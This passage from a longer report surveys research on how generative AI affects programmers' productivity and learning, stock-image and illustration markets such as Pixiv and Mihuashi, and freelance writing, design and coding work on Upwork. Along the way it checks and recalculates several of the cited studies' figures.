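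The researchers estimated the effect on output by comparing each developer's work across quarters in which AI wrote more or less of their code. They also adjusted for changes that affected all developers in a given quarter. At the average American level of AI use, developers made 3.6% more commits. Experienced developers made 6.2% more, and the researchers found no meaningful effect for the others. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti said, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

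AI users were also more likely to combine software libraries (collections of ready-made code) that they hadn't used together before, but this effect too appeared mainly among experienced developers.

The classifier sometimes mistakes human code for AI code. Daniotti and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on the years before AI coding tools existed, when every detection was wrong, and found no link between detections and output. They also calculated that classifier errors probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

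A harder problem is that a developer with a quiet quarter at work may have more time both to try AI and to write code for a public project. The researchers acknowledge that their method isn't ideal for establishing causes. But spare time can explain the difference between veterans and newcomers only if it matters more for veterans. AI may also have helped newcomers, but by too little to show up in the data.

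### Experienced developers who worked more slowly

A well-known experiment found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, which casts doubt on the idea that they gain most from it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The researchers belong to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed real tasks from their projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

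Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

AI slowed the developers down partly because they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects were also difficult for AI because they averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. The slowdown was greater on issues the developers already knew well, perhaps because an expert who knows where a fault is can fix it faster than they can explain it to the AI.

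The trial by Becker and colleagues included no beginners, so it can't show whether AI would have narrowed the gap. They say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, which is what most untrained makers work on.

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

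METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Some also ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard to report how long each had taken.

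Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the other six. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer keeps two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving is one hour out of eight, or 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all four, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

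The gain may also vary between people with similar experience. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

Researchers can ask people how much AI helps them instead of making them work without it, but the answers may be badly wrong. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

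### Who benefits from agents

Most early productivity studies tested autocomplete or chatbots, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out. Evidence on agents is newer and suggests that experienced programmers use them more readily.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that used Cursor. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that, in a comparison of 24 organisations with access and 8 without, weekly merges (changes added to the main code) rose by 39% after Cursor made its agent the default. Developers didn't undo significantly more of their changes over the next six months. They accepted the agent's code 6% more often for each additional 6.6 years of work experience, whereas less experienced workers had been more willing to accept code from autocomplete.

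According to LeadDev, more experienced coders were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation, while others asked it to write code. A plan lets the developer catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. But neither acceptance rates nor types of request measure how much more people get done with an agent.

Adoption at Microsoft changed in a similar way. In the experiment that began in 2022, 79% of junior developers took up Copilot's autocomplete, compared with 74% of senior ones. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when the company introduced agents in early 2026, junior engineers were less likely than mid-level ones to try Copilot's command-line agent, and senior engineers were more likely. One developer thought agents suited people who could break work into small pieces and review the results, but was less sure about juniors who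 "don't know what they don't know". Several senior engineers said they could hand coding to agents while they worked on design, review and coordination.

These studies compare only people who work in software. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people in other occupations succeeded almost as often as software professionals, but on tasks they had chosen themselves.

### Why the results differ

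The main studies sorted programmers in different ways and measured different things.

| Study | Period of the data | Tools | How it sorted programmers | What it measured | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | From 2022 | Autocomplete | Time at Microsoft and job level | Pull requests, commits and builds | Probably newer and junior staff |
| Daniotti and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Any, mostly before agents | Years on GitHub | Commits | Veterans |
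| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Mainly Cursor | All experienced | Time per task | No comparison (veterans slowed down) |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022–2026 | Autocomplete and agents | Recent activity on GitHub | Commits | Less active developers |

The type of tool probably explains some of the disagreement. Autocomplete helps most when someone doesn't remember how to write the next few lines. With an agent, the developer may have to judge whether changes to a dozen files fit together. But Daniotti and colleagues' data end before interactive agents arrived, so agents can't explain why newcomers to GitHub gained so little.

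The word "experienced" can also refer either to years of programming or to how much someone programs now. A manager who learned to program in the 1990s and now writes code once a month has decades of experience but counts as a less active developer. Less active developers could therefore see larger percentage gains even if veterans also see larger gains.

Familiarity with the code may matter more than skill. Recent hires at Microsoft, who were still new to their code, seem to have gained from AI. The developers in METR's first trial had known their projects for years, and they worked more slowly with AI. Both results make sense if AI helps most with unfamiliar code, however good the programmer is. In that case, it would help new employees catch up with longer-serving colleagues without making a weak programmer as good as a strong one.

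Junior staff in a company also have senior colleagues who review their pull requests and can catch AI mistakes the juniors missed, while someone learning alone on GitHub may have no reviewer. But the juniors' extra pull requests take up senior colleagues' time. If a junior goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14, and each takes half an hour to review, a senior colleague spends two more hours a month on reviews. The company experiments didn't subtract that time from the juniors' gains.

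More activity can also mean more trial and error. At Accenture, developers with Copilot ran 92% more builds, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Trial and error, along with the time developers spend on meetings, design and other jobs, may explain why faster coding on a set task doesn't lead to an equally large rise in finished work.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed this research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. Results were more often positive when researchers asked developers for their impressions than when they measured outcomes objectively. That is a good reason to give less weight to surveys in which beginners or experienced programmers say they have become much faster.

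AI probably helps new employees become productive sooner, at least when they use autocomplete and have a reviewer. Experienced programmers seem better at deciding what to ask agents for and what to accept, but none of these studies randomly assigned agents to both beginners and veterans and compared their finished work.

### Whether beginners catch up by learning

Beginners could still catch up if working with AI taught them what experienced programmers know. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write complete answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

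The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more.

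AI didn't make people significantly faster on average either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and found six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
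|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

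The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked how the code works may have been more eager to learn, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would help everyone. The table is still consistent with the randomized comparison, because people who let AI solve their problems got less practice.

The experiment measured learning within about an hour and did not retest participants months later. Only four participants had less than four years' coding experience, so most were new to Trio but not to programming. Participants used the assistant through a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because people can use them with even less thought.

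In the support-agent study, by contrast, agents who had been using the AI assistant still resolved problems faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. The improvement was greatest among those who had used it longest and followed its advice most closely, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned from it.

The difference may come from the kind of work. Support agents saw suggested answers to similar problems week after week and had to decide whether to send each one to a customer. A programmer can paste in code and get it to run without reading it. The BCG consultants who programmed with ChatGPT learned no more than those without it, but they too had only a few hours.

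Research outside programming also suggests that the way people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in other learning experiments, people also did better work with AI but showed no improvement, or declined, once they worked alone. It adds that the results depended heavily on how the AI interacted with them.

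Longer-term evidence comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly. This link did not appear among users who had been on teams for two major international student contests. Among those who reached the university-level one in the AI era, users who shifted more towards AI-like practice did better when they worked without AI.

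The contests select people who can solve problems alone, so anyone who had relied on AI instead of learning would probably not have qualified. The results therefore don't show that AI makes talented people better. Ordinary work samples don't filter people this way. Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted program even if only one understands it, and an employer may not find out which one until the program breaks.

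## Who gains and who loses in markets for images and illustration

Newcomers with an image generator can compete directly with trained artists, because someone buying a picture of a tennis ball can see at once what they are getting and may not care whether the seller can draw or owns a camera. An employer, by contrast, may need months to find out whether a programmer understands their own code. In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, trained artists got only slightly better results than laypeople from the same tool.

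### How cheaper pictures change a market

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) describes this competition with a simple model. When AI makes pictures cheaper to produce, more people offer them for sale. A buyer searches, looks at a picture and buys it if they like it enough. A larger selection attracts more buyers, but each picture also competes with more others.

Suppose 1,000 buyers visit a market with 100 handmade pictures. Each buyer looks at one picture at random, and 25% buy it, for 250 sales. Sellers then add 100 AI pictures that buyers like a little better, so 35% of the people who see one buy it. If no extra buyers come, 500 people see each kind of picture, and they buy 125 handmade pictures and 175 AI pictures. Total sales rise from 250 to 300, but sales of handmade pictures fall by half, even though those pictures are as good as before. Economists call this crowd-out,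 a fall in existing producers' output or sales caused by new supply.

The market can also shrink. If only 10% of people who see an AI picture buy it, total sales drop to 175, and buyers who keep finding poor pictures may stop visiting. Whether the market grows or shrinks depends on how much AI saves sellers and how much buyers like the results, so theory alone is not enough to predict it.

### A marketplace that let AI into some categories

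Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for brochures and articles. Buyers pay a monthly subscription, all images cost the same, and the artist receives about a third of the price. If a $30 plan includes ten images, an artist earns about $1 for each of their images the buyer uses.

In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It kept them out of its editorial section, mainly because of copyright worries. That section covers news and real brands, so a seller could offer an AI picture of a tennis ball but not one of a Starbucks café. The researchers treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market and used difference-in-differences to compare ordinary keywords with 395 brand names.

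Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the newest estimates of the effect on the markets open to AI.

| Outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

The 2025 version found the same pattern, but with effects of different sizes, including a 119% rise in new images and a 48% rise in sales. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports lower figures of 78% and 39% for that version, but these are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. A difference of 0.39 means sales were multiplied by e^0.39 ≈ 1.48, a 48% rise.

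The number of images grew faster than sales, so average sales per image fell by about 23% (1.82 / 2.36 ≈ 0.77). A seller with an image generator can make up for this by uploading more images, which is usually not possible for a photographer who has to travel and hire models.

Sales of non-AI images and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. The remaining artists may still have been harmed, because if mostly weaker sellers left, as the researchers believe, the average should have risen. The 29% also includes artists who switched entirely to AI, so not all of them stopped selling pictures.

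Some artists reacted before they had any competition. Output of non-AI images fell by about 14% in the six months between the announcement of the new policy and its start.

### What buyers of stock images got

Prices were fixed, so buyers could gain only from better or more varied pictures. To measure quality in the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on sales from before AI images arrived. When shown one image that had sold and one that had not, the program rated the sold one higher about 72% of the time. A high score therefore means that an image resembles what used to sell, so imitations of old bestsellers would also score well. The rise in sales is better evidence that buyers liked the new images, because buyers could see the AI labels and bought the images anyway.

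The two versions of the study differ on variety. The first found that AI images added variety because they were unlike the marketplace's older stock. The second found that AI images were heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, while artists working without AI moved into niches. Both findings can be true, because AI images could differ from the older stock and still closely resemble one another.

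Buyers with unusual needs probably gained most. In the 2025 version, sales rose by about 63% for keywords that had few images before AI and by about 35% for those that had many. Goldberg and Lam warn that AI images are taking over niche markets almost completely. This is mainly because so many AI images were added. They estimate that non-AI output fell by only 13% in the smaller markets, compared with 25% in the larger ones.

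Non-AI pictures of people also held up somewhat better than other non-AI pictures. The marketplace requires a signed release for any recognisable person, and that rule may be harder to meet when an AI-generated face happens to look like a real person.

The brand keywords are an imperfect comparison group because their market was quite different. Before AI, 82% of new images for brand keywords sold, compared with 24% for ordinary keywords, although output for both groups had followed similar trends. The study would also overstate the fall in non-AI output if photographers switched from ordinary subjects, such as tennis balls, to branded shops. The researchers got similar results when they gave more weight to brand keywords whose images were least like those in the ordinary markets. Their data show only whether an image ever sold, not how often, but most stock images never sell.

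### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website where people share anime and manga art, much of it showing characters from existing games and series. Viewing is free, and artists use the attention to sell subscriptions, books and commissions. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan released an anime image generator, NovelAI, for as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. A comic character needs the same hair and clothes in every panel, and the generator couldn't keep such details consistent.

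*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them switched mainly to AI. By March 2023, illustrators were uploading 10.1% fewer posts than they would have if their output had followed the comic artists' trend. The fall was 11.3% when counting only posts without AI.

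If AI also discouraged some comic artists, the true fall among illustrators was larger.

Illustrators who linked to websites where they sold their work cut uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the rest. The most productive 1%, who had posted about 12 or more times a month, cut uploads by about 15%, while the least productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details, but they couldn't observe this kind of use. The pattern may explain why earlier studies of successful artists found larger falls, of 21% to 38%.

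Viewers' behaviour changed more than the artists' did. Bookmarks, which save a post to a viewer's collection, fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% per illustration compared with comics. That is a serious loss for an artist who turns a small share of viewers into paying subscribers, although the researchers had no data on income. Illustrations had already declined somewhat relative to comics in the two months before the launch, which the researchers attribute partly to an unusually large comics fair in August.

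Kim and colleagues compared franchises to test whether AI pictures caused the losses. They scored each franchise by dividing the number of AI illustrations that newcomers uploaded per month after the launch by the number of all illustrations uploaded per month before it. A franchise that got 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 500 AI ones from newcomers a month after it scores 0.5. The score was high for the game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for *Detective Conan*. Their estimates imply that bookmarks per illustration fell about 45% further in a franchise with a score of 0.5 than in one with no AI pictures. Uploads fell about 7% further, but that link is weaker and could be due to chance.

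Artists may also post less out of protest. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose studied how artists respond to platforms' AI policies (NYU Stern, 2026). According to their abstract, reproduced by Compass Lexecon (2026), artists reduced their activity on the Chinese platform Lofter because of what its stance signalled about the role of AI, not because of particular tools. They worried about replacement, poor quality and copyright. Protest could also explain part of the fall in uploads on Pixiv, especially in franchises where AI copied a lot of fan art, but it can't easily explain the fall in bookmarks, because viewers make those.

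Some of the most exposed illustrators adapted. They used fewer of the tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from slightly more franchises, presumably so that AI pictures were less likely to flood all their subjects at once.

Newcomers made about 90% of the AI pictures on Pixiv. The 23,000 illustrators who joined after the launch and worked mainly with AI posted 15 times a month on average, about ten times as often as established illustrators. Pixiv doesn't record whether its users have art training, so this group could include art students and professionals with second accounts as well as untrained people.

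### Commissions after a leaked model

Three days after the image generator NovelAI launched, hackers stole it and put it online for anyone to download free. It spread quickly in China, where access to foreign image generators had been very limited. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied the effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where clients post a description and a price range, and artists offer to do the work. Using 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023, they compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the model could produce well, with wallpapers, which it could not.

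The paper reports that AI lowered the average price by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and raised revenue by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36% of the old price would have reduced revenue by about 20%. The mistake is again to read differences in logarithms as percentages. Correctly converted, the average price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%. For example, if clients had once offered 1,000 yuan each for ten drawings, they would now offer about 530 yuan each for 33 or 34, and the total would rise from 10,000 yuan to about 17,700.

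An illustrator who draws everything by hand still takes as long over each picture, so at the new average price they would earn about half as much per hour. But the average fell partly because most of the growth came from people ordering pictures for personal use, who placed about 130 more orders a week. Orders with commercial rights rose by about 37 a week and their average price fell by only 9%, so an artist who mainly worked for game studios may hardly have noticed the change.

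Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders completed after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that established artists gained most and should embrace AI. Clients still had a reason to pay for drawings when a free program could make them. A client who orders a character usually wants changes along the way, and the models of the time were bad at small corrections, which an artist could make by hand.

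However, the study doesn't record which artists used AI. The 97% could be artists who drew faster with it, or artists who drew by hand for lower pay. The data end less than five months after the leak, which gave newcomers little time to build the portfolio clients look for. The study compared only two kinds of picture, so anything else that made character drawings more popular that winter would look like an effect of AI. With so few groups, the paper's extremely small margins of error mean almost nothing. The prices are the lowest amounts clients said they would pay, not what they finally paid.

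Some clients want work made without AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studies how art commission communities judge artists they suspect of using AI, who might draw live to prove they didn't. This scrutiny suggests that handmade work still has buyers, who may pay more for it if they can be sure it is handmade.

### Artists who adopted AI early

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee analysed over 4 million artworks by more than 50,000 users of an art-sharing website. According to the Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, artists who took up the first image generators doubled their output in the first month, and it later settled at about 25% above its earlier level. Viewers' ratings of their work rose by up to 50% over time. The most original pictures became more original in subject, but the average picture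 became less so.

*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a follow-up study with data to December 2023, found that adopters made more novel pictures than similar artists without AI because they made more pictures altogether. Suppose an artist makes ten pictures a month, of which 10% have a new idea. With AI the artist makes 20, of which 7% have a new idea. That is 1.4 novel pictures a month instead of 1, but viewers have to look through twice as many pictures to find them. At first, a few very productive adopters made most of the novel work. After the free model Stable Diffusion spread, the share made by the most productive tenth fell from about 35% before AI to 23%.

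These artists chose to adopt AI, and they may already have been growing more successful. On Pixiv, the established artists who adopted it were newer to the site and had posted more often beforehand than those who didn't. Higher ratings don't necessarily bring in money. Early adopters also had an advantage that disappears when everyone uses the same tools.

### Who gained in each market

| Group | Stock images | Pixiv | Mihuashi commissions |
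|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers or viewers | Gained choice at the same price | Got more pictures, benefit not measured | Paid less on average |
| Artists who adopted AI | Gained sales as a group | Very few among established artists, income unknown | Not recorded |
| Newcomers | Many entered, mostly with AI | Made most AI pictures, income unknown | Won under 3% of completed orders |
| Artists without AI | Lost 28% of sales | Lost about 30% of bookmarks per illustration | Not recorded |
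| The platform | Probably gained | Unclear | Gained commission as revenue rose |

The effects on Pixiv and Mihuashi differed even though the same image generator reached both within days. On Pixiv and the stock marketplace, people choose among finished pictures, so an AI picture can take the place of another. On Mihuashi, the client wants a picture that doesn't exist yet, and the artist still has to work out what the client means. Established artists therefore seem safer taking commissions than selling finished pictures. But newer generators accept requests for small changes, so commissions may protect artists less now than in early 2023.

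The platforms' gains depend on how they make money. Mihuashi takes 5% of each order, so its income rises with total sales. The stock marketplace sells subscriptions, so extra downloads benefit it only if they attract or keep subscribers. Pixiv earns money from advertising, premium accounts and commissions on artists' sales. AI pictures could bring it more visitors, but it could lose income if popular artists leave.

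The table leaves out people who make a picture instead of buying one. A café owner who generates a logo saves a designer's fee but appears in none of these markets. The studies therefore probably understate both the gains to people who need pictures and the losses to people who sell them.

The data on images are also old. The Pixiv and Mihuashi data end in early 2023, and the data in the 2025 version of the stock-image study end around the start of 2024. More recent evidence comes from books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon with sales records from 2023 to June 2026. The number of books that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per book fell by more than half. Books without AI text fared worst in the genres where AI was most common. None of the books disclosed whether AI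 had written any of the text, so readers who wanted to avoid AI text had no label to help them.

### Whether paying artists would change the result

Developers trained image generators on pictures by the artists those generators now compete with. Goldberg and Lam cite an estimate that Midjourney trained on over 100 million images without their owners' consent. In the United States, whether developers may do this without paying depends partly on "fair use", a legal exception to copyright. One test is whether the new product harms the market for the original, and the fall in non-AI sales supports the artists' claim that it does. Developers can reply that AI images are often unlike the older ones, but that is relevant to a different test, which considers how much of the original they reuse.

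None of the three studies tested whether paying artists when their work is used to train AI would change the result. Goldberg and Lam say their results may support some compensation, and that copyright protection could slow the crowding out of human artists by making AI pictures more expensive to produce. They don't estimate whether artists would gain more than buyers would lose.

Much would depend on the form of payment. Suppose a developer makes a one-time payment of $100 million for 100 million training images, or $1 each. A photographer with 500 images in the set would receive $500. If the photographer used to earn $100 a month from stock sales and has lost 28% of that, the payment would cover the loss for about 18 months. But it wouldn't make new AI pictures more expensive to produce, so the competition would continue.

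A royalty could affect competition, depending on how it is charged. Suppose someone uploads 1,000 AI pictures and earns $100 from the few that sell. A 20% royalty on sales leaves $80, still good pay for an evening's work. A fee of ten cents for every picture generated, sold or not, would use up the $100 and give the seller a reason to upload fewer and better pictures. The fee would also raise costs for a café owner who only wants a logo.

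Developers may eventually have their own reasons to pay artists. In the theoretical model in *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024), free use of artists' work can benefit everyone while training data are plentiful, but can harm both society and AI development once new data become scarce. The falls in non-AI output on Pixiv and the stock marketplace make that scarcity more plausible. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) considers whether platforms could regulate AI content by paying original creators, which would put some of the responsibility on the companies that host the pictures.

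Payment might also fail to reach many of the people who lost out. Only about a quarter of the illustrations by established artists on Pixiv were original works. The rest used characters from existing franchises, so the owner of Pokémon might claim the money for a fan's drawing of Pikachu. Paying artists for old pictures also doesn't bring viewers to their new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human work and limits on mass uploads, which would address the loss of attention directly. Pixiv restricted large-scale uploads of AI pictures and changed its filters in May 2023, shortly after the period they analysed. Comparing illustrators' bookmarks before and after that change would show how much such rules help.

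## What happens to freelancers when clients can make the work themselves

Freelance designers and programmers compete with other sellers, as stock photographers do, but they can also lose work to clients, who can now prompt an AI tool instead of writing a brief for a freelancer. How much a freelancer loses depends partly on which tasks AI takes over.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Most jobs mix tasks that need training with tasks almost anyone can do. In the model in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), a worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine can't. Automating the simple tasks therefore raises pay, because fewer people qualify for the harder job that remains, while automating the expert tasks makes the job easier to enter and lowers pay.

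Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of American office jobs. Computers took simple bookkeeping away from accounting clerks but left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, these clerks' hourly pay rose 39% after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell 13%, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, though they acknowledge that employment may also have fallen because fewer, faster workers could meet all the demand.

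Suppose a designer makes a café's logo, menu and signs in ten hours at $40 an hour. The designer spends six hours drawing and choosing type and colours, and four cutting out photographs and saving files in different sizes. If AI does the cutting out and resizing, only the skilled work remains. The designer might then raise the rate to $55 an hour, and the café's bill would still fall from $400 to $330. But if AI does the skilled work, four hours of simple work remain. Many more people could do that, and competition might push the rate down to $15 an hour and the bill to $60.

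Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that routine code is the easy part of a senior engineer's job but the main skill a junior has to offer. A junior freelancer might charge a hair salon $500 for a booking page (20 hours at $25 an hour). Once a coding agent writes the code, the remaining work is to ask about opening hours and test some bookings, which a former receptionist could do for $75 (five hours at $15 an hour). A senior freelancer who used to spend half the week on routine code could spend that time deciding how a payment system should handle refunds, and could probably charge more.

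Autor and Thompson expect entry-level programmers to earn less. They think the number of these programmers may grow, as people join who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills, as many untrained makers do.

The theory assumes that someone in the occupation still has to do the remaining tasks. That is reasonable for accounting clerks, but freelance work often comes as one small job at a time. The café owner can save the files, and the salon can test its own bookings. The freelancer then loses the whole job instead of getting an easier one at lower pay. Autor and Thompson treat this loss as a fall in demand, which reduces employment and can also reduce pay. So when pay falls, AI has probably made the occupation easier to enter if employment rises, but demand for its work has probably fallen if employment falls too.

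### The first months after the new tools

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients post short jobs and freelancers apply for them. Their data run from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare the occupations most affected by each generative AI tool with less affected ones, such as data entry.

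One study found that after ChatGPT came out, freelance writers, editors and proofreaders saw their monthly jobs fall 2% and their earnings fall 5.2% relative to a comparison group. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released earlier in 2022, had almost the same effect on freelancers in design, image editing and art, whose jobs fell 2.1% and earnings 5.2%. The study has no separate estimate for programmers.

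The 2% figure probably understates the loss. A writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work took on 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply about 14% fewer jobs (1 − 0.90 × 0.953). The two estimates differ because the researchers used a mathematical transformation to include months without work, and its results can't be read as ordinary percentages when most months are empty. The earnings figures have the same problem.

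Hui and colleagues found no clear evidence that a good record protected freelancers, whether measured by past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of earlier work, success rate, hourly rate or Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Those with higher past earnings lost more in both writing and images, but many of the other differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion. The journal's press release, INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), states that top performers were hit hardest, whereas the paper calls the evidence for this suggestive.

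Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* suggests that AI let weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for top freelancers. That would fit with AI taking over expert tasks. But top freelancers also kept their prices high, and they may have been doing different kinds of jobs. The data don't show who used AI, so the study can't separate these explanations.

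### Fewer job posts

A freelancer can lose work because clients want less of it or because more people compete for it. Job posts measure client demand more directly than they measure competition. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to "manual-intensive" jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators came out.

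An earlier version of the paper, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), explains how the researchers sorted almost 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. Clients tag each post with the skills they need, such as "Video Editing", and a program grouped tags that often appeared together. The comparison group is data entry, audio services and video services.

The earlier version also gives each type's share of all posts before and after the new tools came out, which allows a rough check. The last column below shows how the number of posts changed per 100 posts in the comparison group.

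| Type of work | Estimated fall in posts | Posts per 100 comparison posts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30% | 81 → 58 (down 29%) |
| Software, app and web development | 21% | 285 → 247 (down 13%) |
| Engineering | 10% | 17 → 14 (down about 20%) |
| Graphic design | 18% | 182 → 180 (down 1%) |
| 3D modelling | 16% | 45 → 44 (down 2%) |

The two methods agree well on writing but not on graphic design, where the simple count hardly changed. This is possibly because the researchers first counted posts by country and week. If their estimate weights all 61 countries equally, a large fall in many small countries can outweigh stable demand in a few big ones. The 18% figure may then describe a typical country well but exaggerate the loss of design work across the platform.

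The fall in software posts is better supported, but AI may not explain all of it. Technology companies were cutting costs in late 2022 and 2023, which probably affected web development more than audio editing. The researchers left out blockchain and cryptocurrency jobs because those industries were in a slump. Job posts also overstate paid work, since as few as a quarter of them led to a hire.

Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, which suggests that AI is taking over the simple work. That can raise the average pay per job without anyone getting a raise. For example, if clients offer ten small jobs at $200 and ten large ones at $800, the average is $500. If they then do five of the small jobs themselves, the average rises to $600, but freelancers as a group earn $1,000 less. The researchers also found that more freelancers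 were competing for each job.

### Profiles and prices up to March 2026

Both studies end in 2023, before coding agents and before image generators that could reliably edit a picture on request. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) use data on 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 to study whether clients still choose freelancers for their skills and experience or now care more about price.

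The researchers followed 49,610 freelancers and divided what a client sees into four parts: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and past employment, their reputation on Upwork (including reviews and badges), and their hourly rate. They used a language model to turn the text into numbers, then built a statistical model for each quarter to predict how many contracts each person would get.

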